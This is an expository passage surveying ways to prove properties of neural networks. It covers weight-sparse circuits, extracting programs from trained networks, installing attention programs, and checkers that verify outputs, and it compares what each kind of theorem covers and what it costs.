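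Researchers find the circuit for a task by removing as much of the model as they can while keeping the loss on that task at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One circuit, which has nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

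Sparsity should make a proof easier, because a proof has to bound the effect of everything it leaves out. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to the circuit. A proof would have to bound the effect of the other 32 and of anything that changes the numbers the circuit reads. By comparison, a single neuron reads 2,048 numbers in an ordinary model of the width Gao and colleagues mostly used.

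Nobody seems to have proved such a bound, however. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation, and say that full confidence would require a stricter test. Somani came closest, with two circuits derived from their work. He trained a small ReLU network to imitate each circuit on a limited set of abstract inputs, wrote a short program to explain it, and used a solver to check whether the program and the imitation always agree. The solver proved that they do for the bracket circuit. The program for quotation marks had matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input on which it was wrong (an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark). Even the successful proof applies only to the imitation, and not directly to the sparse model's weights.

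A readable circuit can also show that a theorem someone hoped to prove is false. The sparse model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a "bracket opened here" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 20 tokens have the same average as one among 10, so no threshold can always distinguish one open bracket from two. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on them too. A proof that the model closes brackets correctly would have to limit the length of the list.

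Most of a sparse model is still unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. The description held up reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. These functions are more precise than the neuron descriptions discussed earlier, but they only describe when a weight matters on typical text and give no upper limit on how much it can matter on other inputs.

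Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. By comparison, verifying seL4's fast path for messages eventually reduced speed by about 1%. Gao and colleagues think models like theirs are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two. This could help explain an existing model, but a proof would then have to bound the translation error, just as a proof that uses a sparse autoencoder has to bound the autoencoder's error.

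### Turning a trained network into code

One can also extract a network's algorithm and write it as a program, instead of making the weights readable. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Opening the AI black box* for small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and keep a list of numbers as memory. The researchers look for the smallest network that makes no mistakes in testing. Its memory often takes only a few distinct values, apart from some noise. Their tool labels these values with bits or whole numbers, tabulates how each input changes them, and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

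For a network that adds binary numbers, the memory has four values, which represent an output digit and a carry. At each step, the extracted program takes the next digits s and t of the two numbers:

    digit      =  1 if an odd number of carry, s and t are 1, otherwise 0
    new carry  =  1 if at least two of carry, s and t are 1, otherwise 0

This is the usual school method, and the program is the same one as in the earlier Dafny proof. The proof is by induction, using the fact that digit + 2 × (new carry) = carry + s + t.

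They tried 62 tasks and got correct code for 32. Every network in the benchmark had learned its task perfectly as far as testing could show, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. Some groups of similar tasks show how uneven the results were:

| Task | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Keep a running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
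| Add up the last k numbers | k = 2 to 7 | None |
| Find the smallest or largest number so far | Neither | Both |
| Find the most frequent number so far | None | All three versions |

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fitted it. In others, such as those that found the most frequent number, the memory varied continuously, so it had no distinct values to label.

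The Dafny proof covers only the program, but for binary addition it may be possible to extend it to the network. One would draw a small region around each of the four memory values and prove that, for each of the four possible pairs of digits, the network moves every point in a region to the correct next region. That makes 16 problems of the kind automatic verifiers handle. If all 16 were proved, the regions would give an invariant for the trained weights, and by induction the network would add numbers of any length correctly, ignoring rounding errors.

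Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do the reverse of Tracr by turning small transformers trained in the ordinary way into programs. They prove that an exactly equivalent program exists whenever a linear map can replace each of the model's normalisation steps. But the program has a variable for every path through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

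Pruning reduced this to three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one. The pruned program is no longer guaranteed to match the model exactly, because Huang and colleagues accept it if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of random inputs. By that standard, they succeeded on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by simple rules), but only with models that could handle longer inputs than those seen in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the other models never learned a short program.

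For larger models, researchers have extracted programs for individual attention heads. According to Somani, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) used such programs to replace a substantial fraction of the heads in GPT-2-style models, with a moderate loss of quality. Somani wanted exact agreement and first looked for a small circuit inside a trained model. A bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Repeating the search with 512 prompts raised the second score to 255 of 256.

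He then changed the model to make the proof easier. He replaced attention heads with programs, as described earlier, removed all 25 normalisation layers, and retrained only the weights that carry the programs' results. In 67 seconds, a solver proved that the resulting quotation circuit is right on 1,280 listed prompts and stays right if each of its final numbers changes by up to 0.01. Together, the changes raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) from about 23.0 to 25.6 on web text.

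As Somani says, running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would show that its answers are right, so the proof mainly adds a guarantee of tolerance to small changes. The proof also doesn't explain how the original model closes quotations. With the two relevant heads switched off, that model still got 1,256 of the prompts right using some other mechanism.

*BlockCert* (2025) attaches a certificate to each substitute extracted for a transformer block. The certificate records how closely the substitute matches the original block on a given dataset. Anyone can recheck it automatically, but it does not cover other inputs.

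### Proving the system around the network

The last approach leaves the weights alone. The proof about the car in a crosswind, by Daggitt and colleagues, has two parts:

    for every function f:   if f meets the specification, the car stays on the road
    the trained network meets the specification

Only the second part depends on the weights, and an automatic verifier has to prove it. A line of ordinary code could make it unnecessary. The specification requires the network's output to be within 1.25 of s′ − 2s, where s and s′ are the new and old sensor readings. Suppose the car uses this instead of the raw output:

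    output  =  the number closest to network(s, s′) that is within 1.2 of s′ − 2s

The specification now holds for every network, even one with random weights, but the car ignores the network whenever its output differs from the fallback formula's by more than 1.2. This works because people already had an acceptable formula.

A checker can also reject a bad answer instead of correcting it, as CompCert's checker does for register allocation. How often the system gives an answer then depends on the network, which has not been proved correct.

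When a network's output is a program, one check can cover every future run of that program. Proof-carrying code, which inspired *BlockCert*, used this idea before language models existed. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so doesn't have to trust the supplier. A language model can now be the supplier, as it was for the no-crash proofs described earlier.

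Language models have also begun to write proofs for compilers. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes about 6,000 lines of Rocq that a language model wrote to prove one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct for programs that terminate. The model followed a technique that people had developed for a similar pass. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The original took about three person-years, but the agents started from its design and proofs.

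These theorems hold whatever is in the model's weights. But the approach suits only tasks in which a program can check the answer, and many of the things people ask of AI systems are not like that:

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | That the factors multiply to give it | Nothing important |
| Write a sorting function | A proof that it sorts every list | Nothing important |
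| Choose a drug dose | That a model of the body predicts a safe concentration | Whether this patient's body matches the model |
| Label a photograph | That the label is on an approved list | Whether the photograph shows a cat |
| Summarise a report | That every quotation appears in the report | Whether the summary leaves out the main point |
| Advise someone on a career | Very little | Whether the advice is good |

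For the photograph, the checker would have to recognise cats, so it would probably be another trained network. For the summary and the advice, people may disagree about what a right answer is. We can still prove useful limits on how the output is used, for example that a program acting on the advice can't spend more than a set amount. That theorem is about the program's permissions, so the advice may still be bad.

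### What each theorem is about

| Approach | Subject of the theorem | Best result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled weights | The compiled weights | Guaranteed carries in 32-bit arithmetic inside a trained language model | Someone must already have the program |
| Weight-sparse training | The trained weights, if anyone proves one | A nine-connection circuit, with no proved bound | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
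| Extracted code | A substitute program | Code for 32 of 62 tasks, with one program proved correct | No guarantee about the network |
| Installed attention programs | A modified model | A quotation circuit proved on 1,280 prompts | Perplexity up from 23.0 to 25.6 |
| Checker or enclosing system | The output or its effects | Guarantees that hold for any weights | Works only where a program can check what matters |

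Theorems about compiled weights cover algorithms that people already knew. A network used with a checker can learn anything, but the theorems about checkers don't depend on what it has learned. Weight-sparse training is the only approach here that is meant to lead to a theorem about learned weights in a language model, and so far it has produced circuits that people can read but no proof. When a program can check the answer, there is little need for a proof about the learned weights. For labelling photographs or giving advice, none of these approaches can yet guarantee that the answer is right.
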